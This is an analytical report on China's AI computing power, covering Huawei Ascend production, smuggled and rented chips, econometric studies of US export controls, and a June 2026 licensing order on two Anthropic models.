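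Huawei forecasts about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei says it already has the orders. That revenue would average about $8,000 per chip across 1.5 million chips, well below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. Most of the chips are cheaper models, but even allowing for that, the two figures are only roughly consistent.

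### Factories and memory

SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on a process that fits about 113 million transistors into each square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC cannot make its chips much denser without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and its next process should improve density by only about 20%. A Chinese company showed a prototype light source for these machines in October 2026, but Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made machines until after 2030.

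SMIC also gets fewer working chips out of each wafer. If A is a chip's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area, then:

Share of chips that work ≈ e^(−A × D)

The processor in Huawei's 910C consists of two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 uses two of about 400. If a factory left an average of one defect per 500 square millimetres (an invented figure), about 26% of the larger pieces would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably switched to smaller pieces so that more of them would work, since many of the large ones reportedly came from TSMC and Huawei now has to rely much more on SMIC.

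The investment bank JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC aims to increase its output at 7 and 5 nanometres fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month.

For now, memory limits Huawei more than processors do. Chinese companies stockpiled over 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use it up in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on CXMT, which has only begun to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase its production of this memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

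Even with that twentyfold increase, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it has no foreign memory. That would be about 1% of Nvidia's output. Two ratios explain the result:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's usable high-bandwidth memory, as a multiple of Huawei's Chinese-made supply | 73 | 11 |
| Nvidia's calculating speed per gigabyte of memory, as a multiple of Huawei's | 2.7 | 9 |
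| Resulting gap in computing power | about 200 | about 100 |

China catches up quickly in memory, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that most of the gap remains. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China has 18 times as much capacity for high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026. Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

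Forecasts this far ahead could easily be wrong. Huawei has said its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, will arrive in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). A better design would get more computing out of the memory Huawei has, though it wouldn't supply the memory it lacks.

### Why many slow chips only partly replace fast ones

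Huawei's main answer to its slower chips is to connect more of them. Epoch AI's figures for the newest products on sale, or nearly so, are:

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Data moved to and from memory per second | 4 terabytes | 8 terabytes |
| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |
| Chips in one high-speed group | 8,192 | 72 |

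Huawei's 950PR and 950DT have the same processor. Tom's Hardware rates the 950PR above the H100, while Epoch AI rates it at half an H100. The ratings probably differ because of the number format. The 950 performs about as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as the H100 does on 8-bit numbers, and the H100 has no 4-bit mode. The Huawei chip is therefore more competitive for developers who can use 4-bit numbers.

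Seven Huawei chips have slightly more calculating speed than one B300, but they won't finish the same training job as quickly. In training, each chip works on part of a calculation and must exchange results with the others before the next step. In an invented example, 1,000 fast chips spend 0.8 seconds calculating and 0.2 seconds exchanging data, so a step takes one second. A group of 7,000 chips, each a seventh as fast, also calculates for 0.8 seconds. If the exchange among so many chips takes 0.6 seconds, the step takes 1.4 seconds. Doubling the group to 14,000 halves the calculation time to 0.4 seconds and returns the step to one second, but only if the exchange gets no slower. The developer has then bought fourteen slow chips to replace each fast one, twice as many as a comparison of calculating speeds would suggest.

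Huawei's large groups make this problem worse in one respect. Inside Nvidia's group of 72, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei cannot provide this across 8,192 chips, so data travelling between distant chips goes through shared links that can become congested. Good software can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well its largest systems perform.

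Running a finished model is easier to divide among chips than training a new one. The first stage, in which the chip processes the user's request, needs a lot of calculation but relatively little data movement, so Huawei designed the 950PR for it and gave it cheaper memory. Many recent models also consist of specialised parts, only a few of which are used for any one piece of text. Huawei can spread these parts over many chips, and the messages between the chips are tiny. A shortage of fast chips therefore probably hinders training new models more than everyday use of existing ones.

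Slower chips use more electricity for the same amount of computing. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performs about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, but it draws nearly four times as much power, so it uses well over twice as much electricity per operation. This makes computing more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because China has plenty of generating capacity.

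Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used satellite images and company statements to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. Its power draw is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An Nvidia server with eight H100s, a product from 2022, draws up to about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, though the Horinger figure includes other equipment. The site has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

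### Licensed, smuggled and rented chips

Licensed imports are the easiest to count because the sellers publish accounts. ChinaTalk estimates that China has legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents since 2020, almost half of which came from roughly 1.5 million H20s. Few licensed chips seem to have followed the H20s. Washington approved sales of the much faster H200, but by spring 2026 Nvidia had not delivered any. American rules required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

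Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This combines two estimates. The first started from nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000. Neither method can establish how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of it, and the result is more sensitive to this rate than to anything else in the calculation.

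ChinaTalk's estimate for the same period was 452,000. Epoch AI also compared trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia.

The amount of computing power that China uses remotely is the least certain of these measurements. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use about a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres, over a third of China's total. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress later gave the same amount for 2026 but a larger total of 4.6 million, which makes the rented share about 22%. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* lowered its estimate of the share to about a fifth. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the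 cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, so the agreement on a fifth to a quarter may be partly coincidence.

The Institute for Progress expected the computing power China rents to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, almost a third of the country's total. That forecast could be far too high if officials enforce the American remote-access rule of November 2026.

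Rented chips also matter more than their share suggests, because they are newer and sit in larger groups. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models. In April it had doubted that Chinese companies could train large models on distant machines, citing delays in the connection. That doubt seems wrong, since the heavy exchange of data happens inside the data centre. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

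### China's share of the world total

ChinaTalk's four estimates give the following total for about the end of 2025:

| Source of computing power | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
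| Total | 2,842,000 | about 1.8–4.8 million |

Epoch AI's count of all leading AI chips sold worldwide was about 20 million H100-equivalents. China's share is therefore:

2.84 million ÷ 20 million = 14%

ChinaTalk's range for the total works out to 9% to 24%. Its limits match the sums of the four low figures and the four high ones, which makes the range wider than it needs to be, because all four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a standard approximation (taking the square root of the sum of their squares) narrows the range to roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million, or 11% to 20%. They may not be independent, since a company that can rent chips has less reason to smuggle them. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's raises the middle estimate only to 15%.

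A second ChinaTalk writer instead estimated how much computing China's AI companies needed to train and serve their models, and also reached about 2.8 million. The writer calls this method less precise, so the match is at most weak support for the first estimate.

Published estimates of China's share of AI computing power vary mostly because they cover different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives just over 5% for the end of 2025, but it counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips owned by Chinese companies and excludes smuggled ones. The same categories in ChinaTalk's data come to about 6%. Adding smaller Chinese chip makers and smuggled chips raises that to 9%, and adding rented chips brings it to 14%.

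The "Chinese-made" category also includes chips with important foreign components. More than half of the category consists of Ascend 910Cs, many of which contain processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. China's output of chips without such components was much smaller.

China's share may have fallen since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the world total would be about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and the Institute for Progress's estimate of 4.6 million for China would be about 9% of it. If this estimate is as uncertain as ChinaTalk's, China's share would be between about 6% and 16%.

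Chinese figures suggest faster growth. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports that an official of a state research institute counted 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power in China at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. That is almost exactly the world's growth rate, so China's share would have held steady. An exaflop is a quintillion operations a second. If the official meant 16-bit operations, the total equals about 2.6 million H100s, compared with the Institute for Progress's figure of 3.6 million, which excludes rented chips. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* gives a lower forecast of 88% growth in Chinese computing power in 2026, from the consultancy IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur, which sells the equipment.

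### What the shortage has done to Chinese models

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026 and said it had adapted the model to Huawei's Ascend chips. It gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to prepare for the launch. Orders for Ascend chips followed, and the price of the Ascend 950PR reportedly rose by about 20%.

It is less clear whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei chips. Reuters reported that Huawei's Ascend chips did some of the training, but Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that Huawei did not specify which part. Most of the computing goes into pre-training, when the model first learns from trillions of words and word fragments, and much less goes into later stages such as fine-tuning. DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips, but returned to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers failed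 to get a training run to finish. V4 is therefore only weak evidence that Huawei's chips can train a leading model, though it is good evidence that they can run one once it is trained.

Chinese companies have also reportedly trained models on restricted American chips, though this is disputed. According to ChinaTalk, Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, analysed Chinese models and concluded that six leading ones, from four developers, show signs that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were used. Nvidia has never had permission to sell those chips in China, but the developers could have rented them abroad, often legally, so even a correct analysis would not prove smuggling. Critics have accused Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, of using restricted chips in Thailand. According to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, China's embassy called this and related accusations entirely unfounded.

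China's best models now score about as well on dozens of tests as the best American models did about six and a half months ago, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Most of the Chinese models are open-weight.

The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends on the test. On Arena, a site where people pick the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. That 39-point difference implies that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. News reports described it as a 2.7% gap, but a percentage of an Arena score means very little.

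Cyber tests show a much larger gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July by the British and American testing institutes, reports two tests. In the first, which used 41 software flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in. Its partial progress still earned it 32%, ahead of 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in this field. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

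Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. It could probably break into a small, badly defended network by itself if someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and the institutes describe their results as preliminary. The institutes tested only cyber skills, so their results are weak evidence of how Kimi K3 compares in medicine or law.

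The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, as a possible explanation for the uneven results. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a developer copying them would collect few examples of advanced hacking.

The Institute for Progress thinks distillation also explains why the general gap is so small. It estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, a larger advantage than it has in computing power overall. By its calculation, as Heffernan reports it, this should put American models about 13 months ahead, but distillation closes roughly half of that lead. China denies that its companies copy American models maliciously. Published research and efficient engineering could also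 have narrowed the lead, so distillation may account for less than the institute estimates.

### A shortage or a replacement for Nvidia

Defenders and critics of the controls often use the same figures. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire, argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that Washington should therefore keep the controls. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2026 that American policy had "already largely backfired", because his company's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero. The broker Bernstein had put that share at 66% in 2024. Morgan Stanley forecasts that the market Nvidia lost will reach $67 billion a year by 2030.

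Both claims can be true, because Huang was talking about market share and McGuire about quantity. Huawei has replaced Nvidia as the main seller of chips in China, but it has not supplied as much computing power as Nvidia would have. As for the second link in the argument that denial defeats itself, China has gained a capable chip industry, but it is still small and still needs foreign parts.

Huang's version also gives Washington too much of the blame. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington had approved them, and its instructions helped keep the H200 out. No one can observe how Huawei would have done if Chinese companies had been free to buy from Nvidia. Huawei's strongest long-term gain may be in software. When developers such as DeepSeek adapt their models to Ascend chips, they find faults that Huawei can fix, which makes the chips easier for the next customer to use.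 Nvidia built much of its advantage this way, and the controls have given Huawei customers that it would otherwise have had to compete for.

Some of China's shortage of computing power may come from a lack of money rather than from the export controls, which also complicates the case for the controls. Goldman Sachs forecast that the largest American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and that China's would spend about $102 billion. That is 12% of the combined total, close to China's share of computing power. Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought the best chips, but they also earn much less. The six leading Chinese AI firms together have about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

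The fourth link, the erosion of controls by new suppliers, depends mainly on how many chips China can spare. In 2026 it could spare almost none, because Chinese customers wanted more Ascend chips than Huawei could make. Even if Huawei had exported its entire output, that would have added less than 4% to what Nvidia ships.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a different objection, that hardware is the wrong target. It argues that smugglers get chips past the controls, that developers increasingly improve models through better methods instead of more computing, and that countries benefit from AI by using it widely, which often takes only small models. Its main example is DeepSeek's cheap and highly competitive models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) similarly found that developers at a Chinese AI conference in July treated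 scarce computing as "a managed condition rather than a crisis".

The usual reply is that better methods multiply the benefit of having more chips. If a new method doubles what every developer gets from each chip, a developer with ten times as many chips as a rival still gets ten times as much, and it can run more experiments to find the next method. DeepSeek also achieved its early efficiency on Nvidia's H800 chips, which the first American controls had failed to block. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power. Two measures it recommends, limits on large training runs and checks on cloud customers, work best for a government that already has some control over the chips.

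The reply works as an argument about who has the best model, but it is much weaker as an argument about whether China can reach a particular level of ability, such as being able to attack a power grid with a model. Better methods keep lowering the number of chips needed for any fixed ability, so a country with a tenth of the computing power gets there later, by about six months judging by recent performance. The value of that delay depends on how the United States uses it, for instance whether software companies can repair the flaws an American model finds before a Chinese one can exploit them.

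## Statistical studies: effects on firms, patents and trade

Economists have tried to estimate the effects of American export controls by comparing affected companies with similar unaffected ones. Most of this research is about the Entity List, because it names particular firms on known dates. The chip rules of October 2022 applied to every buyer in China at once, so researchers had no unaffected Chinese buyers for comparison. There is therefore much better evidence on what happens to firms on the Entity List than on what the chip rules did.

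### How the comparison works

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much the affected group changed, then subtract how much a comparison group changed over the same period:

Effect = (affected group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

In an invented example, a group of Chinese firms filed 100 patents in the year before Washington listed them and 130 three years later. Filings by similar unlisted firms rose from 100 to 150. The estimated effect of listing is the difference between the two increases, 30 − 50, or −20 patents. The listed firms filed more patents than before, but 13% fewer than the 150 they would otherwise have filed.

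The method assumes that the two groups would have grown equally without the listing. Researchers can check whether they moved together beforehand, but not whether they would have continued to do so. Suppose Beijing responded to the listing with subsidies that paid for 15 of the 130 patents. Losing American technology then reduced the listed firms' patents by 35 rather than 20. The figure of 35 better measures what denial does to a firm without government help, but 20 is more useful for judging whether denial works, because Washington has to expect Beijing to respond.

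### What American suppliers lost

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American companies whose Chinese customers were added to the Entity List or one of two smaller Commerce Department lists. It compared these suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer. The study followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after, using supply-chain records up to 2023.

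The suppliers also ended more relationships with Chinese customers that Washington had not listed. They ended 45% to 75% more than the comparison group's record would predict, depending on how closely the researchers matched the companies. The estimate is very imprecise. For the highest figure, the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 3% to over 190%. Suppliers may have feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods to a listed one, or would be listed next. Either way, unlisted Chinese firms gained a reason to look for other suppliers.

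American suppliers also won fewer new Chinese customers. The study's text reports a drop of 60% to 68%, as does *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), the bank's summary for general readers on Liberty Street Economics. But the study's regression coefficients of −0.472 and −0.523 imply drops of 38% and 41%, because a coefficient b in this type of regression means a change of e^b − 1. The published range probably came from leaving out the minus signs, which gives 60% and 69%.

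Within three years, the American suppliers had not made up for the loss of Chinese customers by finding new ones at home or in allied countries. Their revenue was about 8% lower (95% confidence interval 3% to 14%) and their employment about 7% lower than they would otherwise have been. They did not cut investment in buildings and equipment. Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending, so their results do not show whether losing Chinese customers makes American firms less innovative.

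Across 250 events between 2010 and 2022, the share prices of 156 suppliers quickly fell by an average of 2.5% relative to the prices expected from wider market movements. The spread of the results suggests an interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.8%, but the true uncertainty is greater because several suppliers often sold to the same Chinese customer. The study multiplies an average loss of $857 million by 156 to get a total of about $130 billion. A few very large suppliers probably account for much of that total, since the average affected supplier had $15 billion in assets and the median one had $1.9 billion.

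One design choice may exaggerate the estimated damage to revenue and employment. When the US government listed parts of the same Chinese customer several times, Crosignani and colleagues kept the case only if the first listing was the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. This removed 17 of the 156 suppliers. The researchers report that including those suppliers gives similar but noisier results.

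### Where listed firms bought instead

The same study compared listed Chinese firms with unlisted ones that also bought from American suppliers. After listing, firms formed 49% to 60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than they otherwise would have. The Chinese share of their suppliers rose by about a third and the American share fell by about a quarter, while the total number of suppliers hardly changed.

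This is good evidence that denial leads buyers to switch to domestic suppliers, but the comparison is weaker than the one for American companies because the researchers did not compare Chinese firms within the same industry. Many listed firms make electronics or telecommunications equipment, where the Chinese government was already promoting domestic suppliers, so some of the shift might have happened anyway. The estimates are also based on only 211 annual observations of listed firms.

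Companies in allied countries seem to have gained too. Those with a listed Chinese customer had 14% to 17% more revenue after the listing than similar companies without such a customer. Across all non-American suppliers the gain was 3% to 5%, small enough to be due to chance. These figures cover sales to all customers, so they do not prove that the extra revenue came from the listed firms. Crosignani and colleagues point to ASML, which sold lithography machines to Chinese firms for years while Washington was already restricting American equipment. Farrell and Newman's theory predicts this search for suppliers outside American authority.

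The evidence on designing out is less direct because supply-chain records show who sells to whom but not what is inside the product. In these records, a firm gains a Chinese supplier whether it replaces an American chip with a Chinese one or buys the same American chip through a Chinese dealer. The shift towards Chinese suppliers is consistent with designing out, but some of it could be diversion.

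### What happened to the listed firms

Finding new suppliers did not protect listed firms from large losses. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, studied 149 listed firms from 2012 to 2024. They drew their comparison group from about 115,000 unlisted Chinese firms in the same industries, weighting these to resemble the listed ones. All three work at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government.

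Over the five years after listing, revenue was 58% lower than it would have been without it, total assets were 36% lower and employment was 33% lower. All three effects are statistically significant. Profits and solvency did not change significantly. Revenue fell more than employment, which implies that productivity, measured as revenue per worker, fell by about 37%. This estimate is rough because it combines two averages that were calculated separately.

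Albertson and colleagues suggest that restricting what a firm can buy has such a large effect on what it sells because its products may get worse without American components, or because it may be unable to fill its orders. Customers may also avoid a firm that the US government has singled out.

These estimates probably don't apply to China's technology leaders, because the firms in the sample were much smaller. Before listing, they averaged about 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million) in revenue and 640 employees. The United States had listed 1,227 Chinese entities, but the sample includes only the 149 with enough data, including at least three years of reports after listing. This excludes firms that collapsed sooner, which partly explains why listing doesn't appear to threaten solvency.

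The 58% figure may instead overstate the loss to Chinese industry, because a listed firm can move its business to a new or unlisted company, much as Huawei sold its Honor phone business. The listed firm's revenue then collapses while the same engineers keep working elsewhere. Albertson and colleagues could not track such moves.

### Patents, partners and suppliers

The World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found 182 listed Chinese firms in an international patent database. Its main estimate compares firms that Washington listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patenting records, using patents filed from 2006 onwards.

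Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%. The reduction was 14.0% when the researchers weighted patents by how often later patents cited them. The decline is statistically significant, and several other methods also showed a decline, in some cases a larger one.

The entire decline in patenting came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Among firms without American partners, some that might otherwise have filed no patents began filing them. The damage therefore seems to come largely from lost cooperation, so this estimate is a poor guide to the effect of withholding AI chips. On average, listed firms later worked with fewer American and European inventors and more from places such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

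Other Chinese firms felt the effects too. Cao and colleagues used patent citations to trace which technologies depend on which. If Washington lists a chipmaker, for example, the fields that its inventions build on, such as chipmaking tools, are upstream. Fields that build on its inventions, such as phones, are downstream. Patenting fell in downstream fields but rose modestly in upstream ones. (The paper's conclusion credits the rise to downstream firms, but its results clearly show the reverse.)

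*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) found a similar pattern, in which listed and downstream firms suffered while upstream firms became more productive and produced more original inventions. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cao and colleagues used the earlier paper's method of tracing these links. Still, the upstream gain is the clearest sign in these studies that denial can help build an industry. A Chinese toolmaker has a better chance of selling to a Chinese chipmaker that can no longer buy American tools.

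A third study, *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), compared patent filings in technology fields that American restrictions covered with filings in fields that they did not. American applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the restricted fields. Local Chinese applications did not fall significantly, but Chinese companies filed fewer patents in other countries. Companies usually seek patents where they expect to sell, so these changes may reflect lost markets more than a reduced flow of knowledge.

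### Why some studies find more innovation

Several other papers, five of which Albertson and colleagues summarise, conclude that denial speeds up Chinese innovation. Liu and colleagues (2024) studied Chinese importers exposed to a 2007 American rule on exports for military use, and found that their research spending rose by roughly 50% and their patenting increased. In the other four papers, teams led by Shen, Anwar, He and Hu found that Entity List firms had better innovation performance, higher research intensity or more patents.

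| Study | Who faced the restriction | Effect on innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Listed firms | Fewer patents, with a larger fall after adjusting for quality |
| Cao and colleagues | Fields upstream of listed firms | Slightly more patents |
| Han and colleagues | Firms upstream of listed firms | Higher productivity, more original inventions |
| Liu and colleagues | Importers under the 2007 rule | More research spending and patents |
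| Shen, Anwar, He, Hu and their colleagues | Listed firms | More innovation on various measures |

The studies disagree partly because the restrictions they examine differ in severity. The 2007 rule covered certain products for military use, and trusted buyers could avoid the licence requirement. An importer could lose access to one product and still keep its other American suppliers and research partners. The Entity List is much broader, and licence applications under it usually face a presumption of denial. A mild restriction may therefore give a firm a reason to do more research while leaving it the suppliers and partners it needs to do so.

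That cannot explain the results of the four papers that also studied the Entity List, but their measures might. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue. A firm that earns 100 and spends 10 on research has an intensity of 10%. If listing cuts its revenue from 100 to 42, the average fall that Albertson and colleagues found, and its research budget to 6, its intensity rises to about 14%. The firm then appears more committed to innovation, although it spends 40% less on research.

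Patent counts can also mislead, because a firm can file many patents for trivial improvements, and Chinese governments have often rewarded firms for filing. The World Bank estimate becomes more negative after adjusting for quality, so a simple count probably overstates listed firms' innovation. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, though, because the best records come from foreign patent offices. Chinese applicants filed nearly 1.6 million patent applications in 2022, but only 120,000 of them abroad, and a listed firm that has lost its foreign customers has less reason to file abroad.

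Han and colleagues also found that when Chinese and American technology diverged in a field, Chinese firms patented more but earned less. They interpret this as firms duplicating technology that already existed. Duplication is wasteful for a company, but a government that fears being cut off from foreign technology may want it. A successful but expensive drive for self-sufficiency would therefore produce this same pattern.

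Together, the studies suggest that listing usually weakens a firm for at least several years, while some of its domestic suppliers improve. The evidence that listed firms themselves innovate more is weaker, because much of it could result from how the studies measure innovation.

Alfaro and colleagues (2025) found that China's 2010 limits on rare-earth exports led to more innovation and exports outside China in industries that use rare earths. The limits affected companies in many countries, including some with strong research departments and many foreign partners. Chinese firms on the Entity List had fewer of these advantages.

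### Stockpiles and the choice of targets

Stockpiling can distort the results in both directions. If Chinese customers rush to buy before a rule takes effect, their American suppliers' sales rise temporarily, and the later fall overstates the rule's effect. Crosignani and colleagues found no such jump in their supply-chain records, but those count relationships, not the size of orders. Stockpiles also delay the harm to Chinese buyers, so a short study will underestimate it.

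Revenue at the firms in the MITRE study fits that pattern. It was 35% lower in the first year after listing and 82% lower in the fifth. But the fifth-year figure covers only firms that the US government listed before 2020, which may have been more vulnerable than those listed later.

American officials chose firms to list for their military ties or important technology, and such firms may grow differently from others. Matching on size and past patents helps, but researchers cannot match on secret contracts or on information that only the officials had. Estimates would overstate the harm from listing if an unusually fast-growing firm would have slowed anyway, and understate it if Beijing would have favoured the firm even without the listing. A listed firm may also keep more of its inventions secret, so its patents could fall even if its research did not.

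The listings also affected the unlisted Chinese firms used for comparison. Some lost American suppliers who had become cautious, which makes the listed firms' losses look too small. Others won orders from listed firms, which makes those losses look too large.

Difference-in-differences removes anything that affects listed and unlisted firms equally. If the ZTE ban of 2018 frightened all Chinese technology companies into increasing their research equally, the method would show no effect. The theory of coercion predicts this kind of nationwide response. These studies could therefore find that listing hurts firms even if the American controls as a whole had sped up Chinese innovation.

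National trends can reveal such a response, but without a comparison group they cannot show what caused it. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) linked 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million scientific papers through shared technical phrases to measure how much Chinese inventors draw on each country's science. It found that they increasingly rely on China's own. The trend probably began before the controls, since Han and colleagues found that China's dependence on American technology rose in the 2000s and fell in the 2010s, most of which came before the ZTE ban.

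## The June 2026 cut-off of two American models and other countries' AI programmes

For eighteen days in June 2026, the United States required a licence before any foreign national could use two of its most capable AI models. The requirement covered allies as well as rivals, which makes the episode a useful test of whether countries that are denied access seek self-sufficiency. Chinese spending on chips could as easily come from ambition as from fear of being cut off. Countries such as Canada and France have little prospect of displacing the United States in AI, so ambition is a less likely explanation for their spending.

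### From the first letter to the last

The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, come from the San Francisco developer Anthropic and share an underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards that limit its help with tasks such as finding software flaws, and Mythos 5 has some of them lifted, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. In April, Anthropic gave an earlier version of Mythos only to selected companies and agencies so they could repair flaws in their own systems. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June.

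On Friday 12 June, at 5.21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in California, access to either model anywhere in the world. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice, while Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect immediately. Both could be true if the licence requirement applied at once and officials allowed 90 minutes to carry it out.

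Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Customers lost the newest models and whatever they had built around them, but could still use AI that had been close to the best a few weeks earlier.

The company's engineers met officials almost every day after that. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The annex covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*, and the exemption extended to their foreign staff and Anthropic's. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s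 Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that all of the organisations were American. Fable 5 remained unavailable until Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

As a condition of the release, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to DW.

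### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that particular exports need a licence. Such a letter takes effect without a published rule or any public comment, and officials had already used the method to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter:

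- Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department may impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Under the Export Administration Regulations, it may require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The regulation on military intelligence fits the order badly because it concerns named countries, yet Lutnick applied the requirement to Canadians and Japanese as well. An essay for the Harvard Law Review makes this criticism and adds that Lutnick did not explain what military intelligence services could do with the models. Mayer Brown found no precedent for requiring licences for every foreign person on these grounds.

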